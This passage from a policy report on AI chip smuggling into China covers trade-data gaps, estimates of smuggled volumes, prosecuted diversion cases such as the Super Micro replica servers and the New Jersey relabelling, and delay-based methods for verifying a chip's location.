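Here M is what the importing country recorded, X is what the exporting country recorded, and c is the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the price. The factor k allows for re-invoicing, in which a trading company buys the goods at one price and bills the final buyer at a higher one while the goods travel directly between the two countries.

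The calculation includes freight because the World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* values Malaysia's exports as they leave port, while import figures in China and most other countries normally include freight and insurance. On re-invoicing, Epoch AI suggests restricted chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

| Adjustment | Malaysian exports after adjustment | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.60 billion | $3.20 billion |
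| Freight and insurance add 10% | $0.66 billion | $3.14 billion |
| The same, and a middleman doubles the price | $1.32 billion | $2.48 billion |

Ten per cent is generous for a light, expensive cargo, yet it leaves most of the gap unexplained. The price would have to rise more than sixfold between the two countries to explain the whole gap.

Customs codes are a more serious problem because none of the six-digit codes that countries share is specific to AI hardware. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231 as a stand-in for AI chips and 847180 for servers, but the first covers processors and controllers of every kind, and the second covers a mixed group of data-processing machines. World Trade Atlas also warns that such codes are broad. If a Malaysian exporter files a server under one code and the Chinese importer files it under another, a gap appears in the trade data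 even though both declared it. An analyst can test for this by adding up neighbouring codes on each side and comparing the totals.

The rules for naming the other country can also create a gap, even when both countries report accurately. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made, but exports by their last known destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who resells it to Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia.

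Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. TrendForce (2025) describes two plants in the state of Johor: a Wiwynn plant that began mass production in 2023, and a Super Micro plant that began shipping in late 2024 and can make up to 5,000 racks a month. If an ordinary rack sold for $100,000 (an invented price), five months of the Super Micro plant's full output would be worth $2.5 billion. It seems unlikely that so much went to China through third countries, but production capacity alone does not rule it out.

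Transit trade makes the data even harder to interpret. A server that arrives at Kuala Lumpur airport from Taiwan and leaves from the same free trade zone may never enter Malaysia's ordinary trade statistics. If it goes on to China, China should by the usual convention record its origin as Taiwan. If China reports large server imports from Malaysia, the servers could therefore have been made there, or they could have been made elsewhere and declared with a false origin.

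Two further checks would help distinguish these explanations. The analyst could look for the missing servers in Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore, and in what those places sent on to China. The analyst could also calculate the average value per machine, since customs services usually record the number of machines beside the total value. An average of several hundred thousand dollars would suggest AI servers, and a few thousand would suggest ordinary ones.

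Epoch AI describes the gap as "consistent with" about $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the entire $3.2 billion represented servers at $300,000 each, about 10,700 servers, or 85,000 chips, would have taken this route. The gap is large enough to justify asking both governments for the underlying records, but investigators cannot use it to identify a single shipment or company.

### Why the records stay apart

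Companies have commercial reasons to keep customer lists and prices secret, and American export law gives them little incentive to trace chips past the first sale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) adds that BIS can impose civil penalties without showing that a company knew of a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so.

Governments have the records that companies withhold, but each government's records cover only part of the route. Taiwan's show what left for Malaysia, Malaysia's show what its traders declared, and China's show what arrived. China publishes totals by product and country, but not the importers' names.

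The United States has tried to persuade other governments to fill these gaps. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips to the country, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). Later that year Malaysia began to require permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin, which gives its customs officers a reason to collect the information.

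According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud and breaches of its own laws. It has charged people who allegedly lied to server suppliers by saying that Singaporean companies would be the end users. If a buyer did not lie about the end user, Singapore may have no case to investigate and therefore little information to share.

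Forged papers limit what sharing trade records can achieve. According to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), Malaysian customs seized 30 servers declared as electric components at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in October 2026. Sharing that declaration would not have shown that it was false. Comparing records made by people with different interests is more useful. An airline weighs a crate because it charges by weight, and an insurer needs a realistic value even if the invoice gives a false one.

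Outside researchers have the same problems and even less access. Grunewald and Fist note that open-source researchers uncovered large-scale chip smuggling to Russia with help from Ukrainian soldiers, who collected Russian weapons containing the chips. Nobody can collect chips this way in China, where people who help researchers may also risk retribution from the state. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS gather much of the data for a chip register by requiring notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership, but smugglers would not report their own sales.

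### Paying for tips

A warehouse worker who watches colleagues relabel servers may know the names of the people involved, the serial numbers and the destination. Trade statistics never provide such "detailed data", Grunewald and Fist's term for information specific enough to lead directly to enforcement.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay for such information. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it, and the Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* gives its main terms:

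- BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure platform for reports.
- A credible report would have to trigger a formal investigation within 60 days, with an update to the whistleblower every 30 days.
- A person whose original information led to successful enforcement could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected.
- Employers could not dismiss or harass employees for lawful reports, and BIS would keep whistleblowers' identities confidential.
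- Federal employees could not claim awards for information they found in the course of their duties.

Fines for export violations would fund the whistleblower scheme. For example, a whistleblower would receive between $1 million and $3 million from a collected fine of $10 million.

The bill is not yet law. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) listed the Senate version in June 2026 as waiting for action on the House floor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill on 22 April, but the full House does not appear to have voted on either version. A bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

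The House version would be open to people who are not US citizens, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. This matters because many of the likely witnesses work in Asia. It would pay an award only if the collected fine exceeded $1 million. A clerk who exposed a front company in Hong Kong might receive nothing, because the company would have no assets for the United States to seize. People would have a stronger reason to report server makers and distributors, which can pay large fines. The scheme's protection against dismissal would be hard to enforce against a Malaysian or Chinese employer.

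Grunewald and Fist recommend modelling the whistleblower programme on the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which they say has helped the regulator collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Financial regulators can often collect penalties from an American bank or company. BIS would find this harder when the offender and the assets were both abroad. An international mission would have no fines to share with whistleblowers, although it could pass their reports to BIS.

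### Estimates of how many chips reached China

No government has published a count of smuggled chips. The best-known public figures are estimates from models based on news reports and court papers, with adjustments meant to account for unreported smuggling.

In a June 2025 report published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI, which later reused the model, gives the inputs as 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

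The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller. Their product is about 118,000 chips, which is close to the published median. The uncertainty comes mainly from the sales per seller, because the upper end of that range is almost 60 times the lower end, while the number of sellers varies only fourfold. Interviews with a few dozen traders do not establish how many chips a typical trader sells, and each trader may have reasons to exaggerate or understate.

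As a cross-check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock stated in the listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers could have advertised the same servers. The paper also claims that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. That claim seems too confident, since the paper's own model leaves a good chance that the total was lower.

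Epoch AI's estimate, dated 29 April 2026, is that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% range). The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. Epoch AI used two separate methods and, for each, ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for every uncertain input.

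The first method starts from allegations of diversion in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reduces the total for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scales it up for cases that nobody has detected. A simplified calculation with middle values goes as follows:

1. The largest case is an indictment of people connected with Super Micro, worth about 141,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them reached China, so the middle value is about 106,000.
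2. Megaspeed's unexplained chips are worth 111,000. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China, which gives a middle value of about 55,000.
3. The other cases add about 30,000, bringing the total to 191,000.
4. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000.
5. It assumes that 25% of diversion has come to light. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000.

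The full simulation produces a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Step 5 accounts for nearly all of the spread. The simplified total is about 190,000 if 80% of diversion has become known, and about 1.5 million if only 10% has.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI bases its estimate of 25% on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that a smuggler is easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. The main text of its report gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Using one range instead of the other would noticeably change the low end of the estimate of how many chips are smuggled.

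The second method estimates smuggling from resale in China. It follows Grunewald and Fist's multiplication but allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. It assumes that middlemen handle about 82% of smuggled chips, and gives a median of 700,000 with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

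Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. The combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is narrower than either separate range, as happens when two independent estimates roughly agree. But these estimates are only partly independent, because both draw on investigative journalism and include several of the same traders, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made another estimate. Epoch AI compares all three, with 90% ranges in brackets:

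| | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100 equivalents, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The medians are fairly close, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate because the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from Grunewald and Fist's model, and Epoch AI used the same model for resale. The totals in the last column differ more because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved a larger share of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. Its figures imply that it counts one B200 as about two and a half H100s.

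In 2026 the news site The Information alleged that one network had moved around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Outlook India reports that Reuters could not verify this. If true, that network alone would have moved more chips than all the allegations in Epoch AI's tally combined.

### What NVIDIA counts

NVIDIA's public position on diversion has shifted. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion and argued that the company's newest systems, at nearly two tons, were too big to smuggle easily, Fortune reported. By October 2026 a spokesperson said the authorities and the media had identified "insignificant diversion", according to Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*. Infobae adds that NVIDIA called this diversion a drop in the ocean compared with the computing capacity China already had.

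On 1 December, Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had reached China, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*. A more cautious committee summary said that Huang had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips, The Straits Times reported in *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

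NVIDIA's "insignificant" and Epoch AI's median of 660,000 describe different amounts. NVIDIA was referring only to diversion that somebody had already identified, and it compared this with all the capacity in China without giving a figure for either. Epoch AI's median also includes smuggling that it believes nobody has detected, which accounts for most of the total.

Epoch AI's tally of public allegations amounts to about a quarter of the AI computing power that China bought legally or made itself. That would be hard to call insignificant if the allegations were true. But the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the tally, and nobody has proved either in court. Without them, the tally falls to about 30,000 H100 equivalents, less than 3% of China's legal and domestic supply, which makes NVIDIA's description much easier to defend.

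NVIDIA has a commercial interest in a low figure, since evidence of widespread smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls on its sales. Huang told the senators that NVIDIA requires its direct customers to obey the export rules but can see very little of what happens once they resell the systems. Most of the alleged diversion happened after that first sale, so the company also had little basis for judging how much of it the authorities and journalists had missed.

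## Smuggling cases and what they show about concealment

AI chips are easy to hide, especially outside a server. The weights below come from NVIDIA's specifications, and the prices are rough market figures.

| | Weight | Size | Price | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 card | 1.2 kg | 27 × 11 × 4 cm | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Eight-chip server | 130 kg | 36 × 48 × 90 cm | $300,000 | $2,300 |

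A suitcase could hold about 15 cards, worth around $450,000. Buyers who train large models usually want baseboards, which are boards with eight chips already joined, and these travel on pallets. In one of the cases below, smugglers' messages appear to describe 30 baseboards on three pallets. At $30,000 a chip, each pallet would be worth $2.4 million.

Equipment that helps customs officers find other contraband is of little use for finding smuggled AI chips. Radiation detectors pick up the gamma rays and neutrons that nuclear material gives off, but AI chips emit neither. Cargo scanners use X-rays to show shapes and densities, so an operator may notice a rifle among machine parts, but controlled and ordinary servers both appear as metal cases full of circuit boards, fans and heat sinks. Even opening the case may not show whether a server is controlled. NVIDIA's H800, which the company once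 sold lawfully in China, was essentially an H100 with slower connections to other chips.

An X-ray can still expose a crude lie, such as servers declared as furniture, but it probably would not expose servers declared as some other kind of electronics. To detect those, an officer would have to open the box and recognise the board, or switch it on.

### Replica servers in Southeast Asia

In March 2026 US prosecutors published an indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the alleged scheme worked as follows:

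1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro, which often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1.
3. Company-1 used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. That was about 5% of Super Micro's revenue in the period, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $300,000 each, that is about 1,700 servers weighing 220 tonnes, enough to fill two or three large cargo aircraft. Servers with newer chips cost more, so the real number was probably lower, but still far too many to carry in luggage.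 If the allegations are true, the servers travelled as ordinary freight, and the concealment was mostly in the paperwork.

Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who identified Company-1 as a Bangkok firm involved in Thailand's national AI effort. They also identified the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several end customers. The Next Web (2026) named the firm as OBON and noted that prosecutors had charged neither OBON nor Alibaba.

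As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

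The defendants also allegedly placed thousands of "dummy" servers (non-working replicas) where Company-1 claimed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors visited one such warehouse in August 2025. The Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment check in December, and prosecutors say Sun and a broker prepared some of the same replicas for it by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them and packing them in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

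The replicas are a problem for any mission that plans to count chips, because reading more serial numbers does not help if the stickers are forged. But where most of the stock is fake, a few strong tests are enough to expose the fakes. If 90% of the servers in a warehouse are replicas and an inspector switches on three at random, she has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. However, an eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, and a warehouse may have nowhere to plug it in. She could instead ask the staff to open the cases, and bring an engineer who knows what should be inside.

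She could also ask why the servers were in a warehouse at all, since expensive chips lose value while they sit in boxes. To run $2.5 billion of servers, Company-1 would have needed about 80 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. A defendant can forge a lease, so a mission could ask the landlord and the electricity company whether the hall and the power supply exist. It would not need search powers to ask, but either firm could refuse to answer.

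The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first led investigators to Company-1, or whether the replicas fooled the Commerce officer. In 2024 the short-seller Hindenburg Research, which profits when a company's share price falls, had publicly accused the manufacturer, Super Micro, of extensive sanctions evasion, according to The Stack. Super Micro denied any breaches, and an inspector could not have learned from such a general accusation which warehouse to visit.

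The Commerce officer at the warehouse could not seize a box or detain Sun, but BIS ordered a freeze on shipments to Company-1 that was still in force at the time of the indictment, Quartz (2026) reported. Police powers were used only in California, where US authorities arrested Liaw and Sun. Chang remained at large. Taiwan, which the servers allegedly passed through, has its own enforcement powers. In August 2026 it indicted nine people, reportedly including an NVIDIA manager and two Super Micro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid server exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

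Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, covering export violations, smuggling, fraud against the United States and obstruction of justice. According to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), he is due to be sentenced in September 2027, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court when it was published. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

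### False labels in New Jersey

The other large American case is better documented, because two BIS agents described the investigation in sworn affidavits. It centres on Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston businessman. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025.

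The network bought chips through intermediaries who claimed the customers were in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand. Some of Hsu's chips went through Singapore and Malaysia on their way to China and Hong Kong. Other goods passed through warehouses in New York and New Jersey, where workers covered the NVIDIA labels with labels for an apparently invented brand, "Sandkyan". Export papers described these goods as adapters.

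Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, gives the sequence of events that exposed the New Jersey operation:

1. On 10 May 2025 agents received information about pallets of NVIDIA chips bound for China. They interviewed a representative of the firm that ran the warehouse, who supplied photographs of the goods.
2. Two days later an undercover agent visited and saw two workers changing labels. One told him that this was for "export purposes".
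3. On 13 May agents returned and removed more than $30 million of chips and other equipment.
4. Agents then searched the export filings of the shipping company that received pallets from the warehouse. Since March it had declared "adapter" shipments that supposedly needed no licence.

The filings listed an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination, which was a warning sign because a freight depot has no use for AI hardware. The American company named on the papers had its address at a shared office in Colorado, where nobody had heard of it. One bill of lading named a Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient of three pallets. These records were informative once agents knew which shipper to look at, but a few lines about adapters would probably have gone unnoticed among all the country's export filings.

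The warehouse had even less information, because its orders gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but didn't describe their contents. Comparing those weights with the customs declaration might expose some false descriptions, but adapters could plausibly weigh about as much as the actual goods.

The smugglers checked their goods more thoroughly than most government inspectors do. After the seizure, they believed the undercover agent had stolen the equipment and offered him $1 million to return it. They insisted on inspecting it first, and sent six people with an inventory and photographs of both sets of labels. The inventory listed 91 H200 baseboards (728 chips), 43 A100 modules and two complete servers. The six opened every box while more undercover agents watched. The smugglers could insist on this because they would not pay otherwise, and an inspection mission usually lacks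 that leverage.

The second affidavit, *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), shows what people inside an operation can reveal. One worker told agents that a New York businessman, Fanyue Gong, had hired him for four or five relabelling jobs and sent instructions through a group chat. The worker suspected that the work was "not a good thing" because he had seen videos about the export rules. He gave his first statement after agents had arrested him on an immigration charge, and an observer could not have arrested him. Some workers in his position might talk to an observer anyway, particularly for a reward, but those in the country illegally would have good reason to avoid any official.

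Agents also had financial evidence. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, and at least $1.5 million came directly from the Hong Kong logistics company. By December 2025 the government had seized over $50 million in NVIDIA technology and cash. Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026. Gong and Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company who allegedly organised the six inspectors, were in custody awaiting trial, and the charges against them were unproven.

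BIS agents had police powers in New Jersey, so they could remove the goods within three days of the first report. BIS had no such powers in Southeast Asia, so if the same pallets had been in a Malaysian warehouse, its agents would have had to ask Malaysian customs to act, and the relabelled boxes might have left before anyone replied.

### Front companies in Tampa and Singapore

A smaller case began with arrests in November 2025. The Department of Justice charged four people living in the United States, Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen, with conspiring to export NVIDIA chips to China. Prosecutors say that Ho and Chen ran a sham property business in Tampa, Florida, bought chips from Raymond in Alabama and sent them to other front companies in Malaysia and Thailand, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Raymond owned a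 distributor licensed to sell NVIDIA products, Fortune (2025) reported, so the chips allegedly left the authorised sales network when he sold them to Ho and Chen.

Two shipments allegedly took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped a third and a fourth, according to The Edge Singapore. If the 400 chips were on baseboards packed as densely as those in New Jersey, they would have filled only five pallets. According to the indictment, as reported in Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025), the group never applied for export licences, so BIS had no application to review and no declared end user to visit. A visit to the Tampa office might have shown that the property business did not exist. US agencies had the power to intervene because the alleged organisers and the goods were in the United States. The charges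 were unproven at the time of the arrests.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over alleged false end users in transactions worth about $390 million. K. Shanmugam, then the law minister, said in March that the inquiry had followed an anonymous tip. He said the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and might contain NVIDIA chips, but he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* repeats reports that chips were on their way to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The fraud charges do not depend on that claim, and prosecutors can prove a lie to a supplier without finding the servers. Singapore's police could investigate the companies and their records but needed Malaysia's help to trace the servers. The charges had not been proven when Transformer described them in 2025.

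In early October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, according to Constantin.

### Which evidence required powers

The evidence in these cases came from very different sources, and a mission without enforcement powers could have obtained only some of it.

| Evidence | Case | Could such a mission have obtained it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | New Jersey, Singapore | Yes, if the informant knew of the mission and trusted it |
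| Warehouse firm's account and photographs | New Jersey | Yes, if the firm volunteered them |
| False labels | New Jersey | Yes, if the owner let it in |
| Company addresses | New Jersey, Tampa | Yes |
| Export filings, bills of lading | New Jersey | Only if customs or the carrier shared them |
| Surveillance footage | Super Micro | Only if whoever held it handed it over |
| Private messages | Super Micro, New Jersey | Only if a participant shared them |
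| Bank transfers | Super Micro, New Jersey | Not normally |
| Undercover work, statements after arrest | New Jersey | No |

A mission would therefore have had a fair chance of finding grounds for suspicion in New Jersey, but a much smaller chance of proving who was responsible, because the evidence connecting particular people to the goods was in private messages and bank transfers. Witnesses may also speak less freely to a mission, because a foreign adviser can't offer them protection or leniency. A warehouse manager who talks to a BIS agent knows that the agent could investigate his firm, so he has something to gain by cooperating.

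Journalists also lack enforcement powers, yet they have found considerable evidence of smuggling. Transformer cites a New York Times report of vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of NVIDIA chips reaching China in three months. Such evidence can show that a trade exists and roughly how large it is. But reporters can use anonymous sources and publish against a government's wishes, while a verification mission that did so might lose its host's consent.

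Police powers would also have been less useful without a tip. In New Jersey, agents knew which warehouse to enter because somebody had told them. A mission that promptly passed the same tip to a host willing to act could have contributed almost as much as an armed agent. Speed would be critical because the workers there needed only a day or two to relabel a delivery.

### Schemes that nobody discovered

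The public record contains only discovered schemes, so it is a poor sample of smuggling as a whole. If 100 careless groups and 100 careful groups smuggle chips, and investigators discover 40% of the careless groups and 5% of the careful ones, they will bring 45 cases, only five of them against careful groups. Anyone who studied those cases would conclude that careful smugglers are rare, although they make up half the total.

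The methods in the court papers may be similarly unrepresentative. A group that did the relabelling in its own building, without an outside warehouse firm, would have had fewer potential informants. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that shell companies in third countries often receive chips lawfully, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear. An inspector may arrive to find no company left to question. American cases probably also over-represent schemes with people or goods in the United States, because US agents can search and arrest there. They may never be able to seize a server that goes from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian reseller and on to China.

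Replica servers also bias the inspection record. If a replica convinces an inspector, BIS records a favourable check, which then counts as evidence that buyers are complying. Nobody knows how many past favourable checks involved this kind of deception. The Super Micro case shows only that prosecutors believe it was possible to stage replicas on a large scale.

Some discovered schemes still succeeded for the buyer. If the indictment is right, customers in China received hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers before anyone was arrested, and American courts cannot order them to send the servers back. Known cases therefore likely understate how well concealment works, because the best-hidden schemes are missing and some of the discovered ones had already delivered most of their goods.

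BIS could get a less biased picture by choosing some of the sites it checks at random, instead of checking only where it suspects a problem, and by testing the hardware as well as reading the labels. If it tested one server at each of 200 randomly chosen sites and found no replicas, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of sites would fail the same test. The sample would still exclude undeclared buildings.

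## Tests of remote location checks on chips

A copied serial number can fool an inspector who relies on labels, but recent AI chips also hold a secret cryptographic key that a replica lacks. In a delay-based location check, a verifier sends a message to the chip, uses that key to confirm which chip is answering, and uses the response time to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance. The verifier can do this from another country.

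### From a reply time to a distance

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number over the internet and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate that the manufacturer created for that chip at the factory.
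5. She converts the reply time into a maximum distance and compares it with the declared location.

The random number must be new each time so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The conversion in step 5 is:

maximum distance = signal speed × (reply time − signing time) / 2

The reply time is divided by two because the signal travels out and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if signing takes no time, a chip that replies in 5 milliseconds is within 500 km. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use 750 km.

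If the verifier does not know how long the chip takes to sign, she can safely assume it takes no time, which only widens the circle in which the chip could be. But a slow signature would make the result much less useful. Forty milliseconds of signing would add 4,000 km to the radius at fibre speed, unless she could show that the chip could not sign faster.

Suppose a company has declared that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is nearby. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away. A signal from the landmark would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back through fibre, or 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum.

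| Reply time | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Guangzhou? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | No |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if part of the route was faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

The 5-millisecond circle also includes Singapore and part of Indonesia, so the reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia. Scher and Thiergart describe the method's precision as relatively low. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the method is much less precise than GPS but good enough for export control. That view is reasonable for Johor, which is far from China, but less convincing for Hanoi, because the Chinese city of Nanning is only about 330 km away and a reply would have to arrive within about 2 milliseconds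 to rule it out.

A verifier with several landmarks can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, which uses past measurements from each landmark to find the chip's most likely position. This can give a smaller area than the circles do, but unlike them, it assumes that the reply had only the usual delays.

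### Satellite positions and internet addresses

*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides location methods into asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based ones. In asset-reported methods, such as GPS, the device reports its own position. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) likens the American plans to Apple's Find My for lost phones. But according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), satellite signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and an owner can falsify them.

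Internet addresses are easier to collect but unreliable. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported 32 of NVIDIA's B300 chips on addresses that databases place in China. It found them through monitoring software that the operators had left publicly accessible. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) notes Lava's caveat that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere. Timing the chips' replies to a landmark near the suspected site could have helped establish where they were, if they had been set up to answer.

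### Fast replies, late replies and two assumptions

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark, because no signal can travel faster than light. If the signature is genuine and the landmark is where the verifier believes it to be, a chip that replies to a landmark in Johor in 5 milliseconds is not in Guangzhou.

A reply can be late for many innocent reasons. Cables seldom run in a straight line, busy equipment holds up traffic, and data sometimes travels between neighbouring countries through a third one. The operator can also add delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that a long reply time does not even show that a chip is outside a forbidden region. Once a reply takes more than about 133 milliseconds, the chip could in principle be anywhere on Earth.

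Because congestion can only lengthen a reply, a verifier would send the challenge many times and keep the fastest answer. If the best of 700 attempts in a week took 40 milliseconds, ordinary congestion would be unlikely to explain the delay, but an indirect cable route still could. The verifier could test that explanation by timing other computers in the same building. If they answered in 4 milliseconds, the operator would have to explain why one rack was ten times slower. AI Frontiers says that deliberate slowing tends to produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations.

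Landmarks near possible destinations for smuggled chips can produce positive evidence of diversion. A signed reply to a Hong Kong landmark within 3 milliseconds would show that the chip is within 450 km of Hong Kong, and therefore not in Johor. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion. However, the buyer of a smuggled chip has a strong incentive to keep it from replying.

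The result also depends on the chip's key, because the check shows where the key is, and this is the chip's location only if the key has never left the chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA stores the key on the chip, where it is hard to remove. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less reassured because NVIDIA did not design its protection to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

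The landmark must also be trustworthy, with an accurate clock and a correctly recorded position. Alpay and Alpay came across a wrong position by accident. One of the 169 public measuring devices they used reported a reply in under a millisecond, although its registered location was too far away for that to be physically possible. They discarded it because its result conflicted with all the others. A verifier who had only that landmark would have confidently placed the chip in the wrong part of the world.

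Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that capable owners could evade the check by interfering with the network or the landmarks, so their "High" rating for its effectiveness looks generous.

### The published experiments

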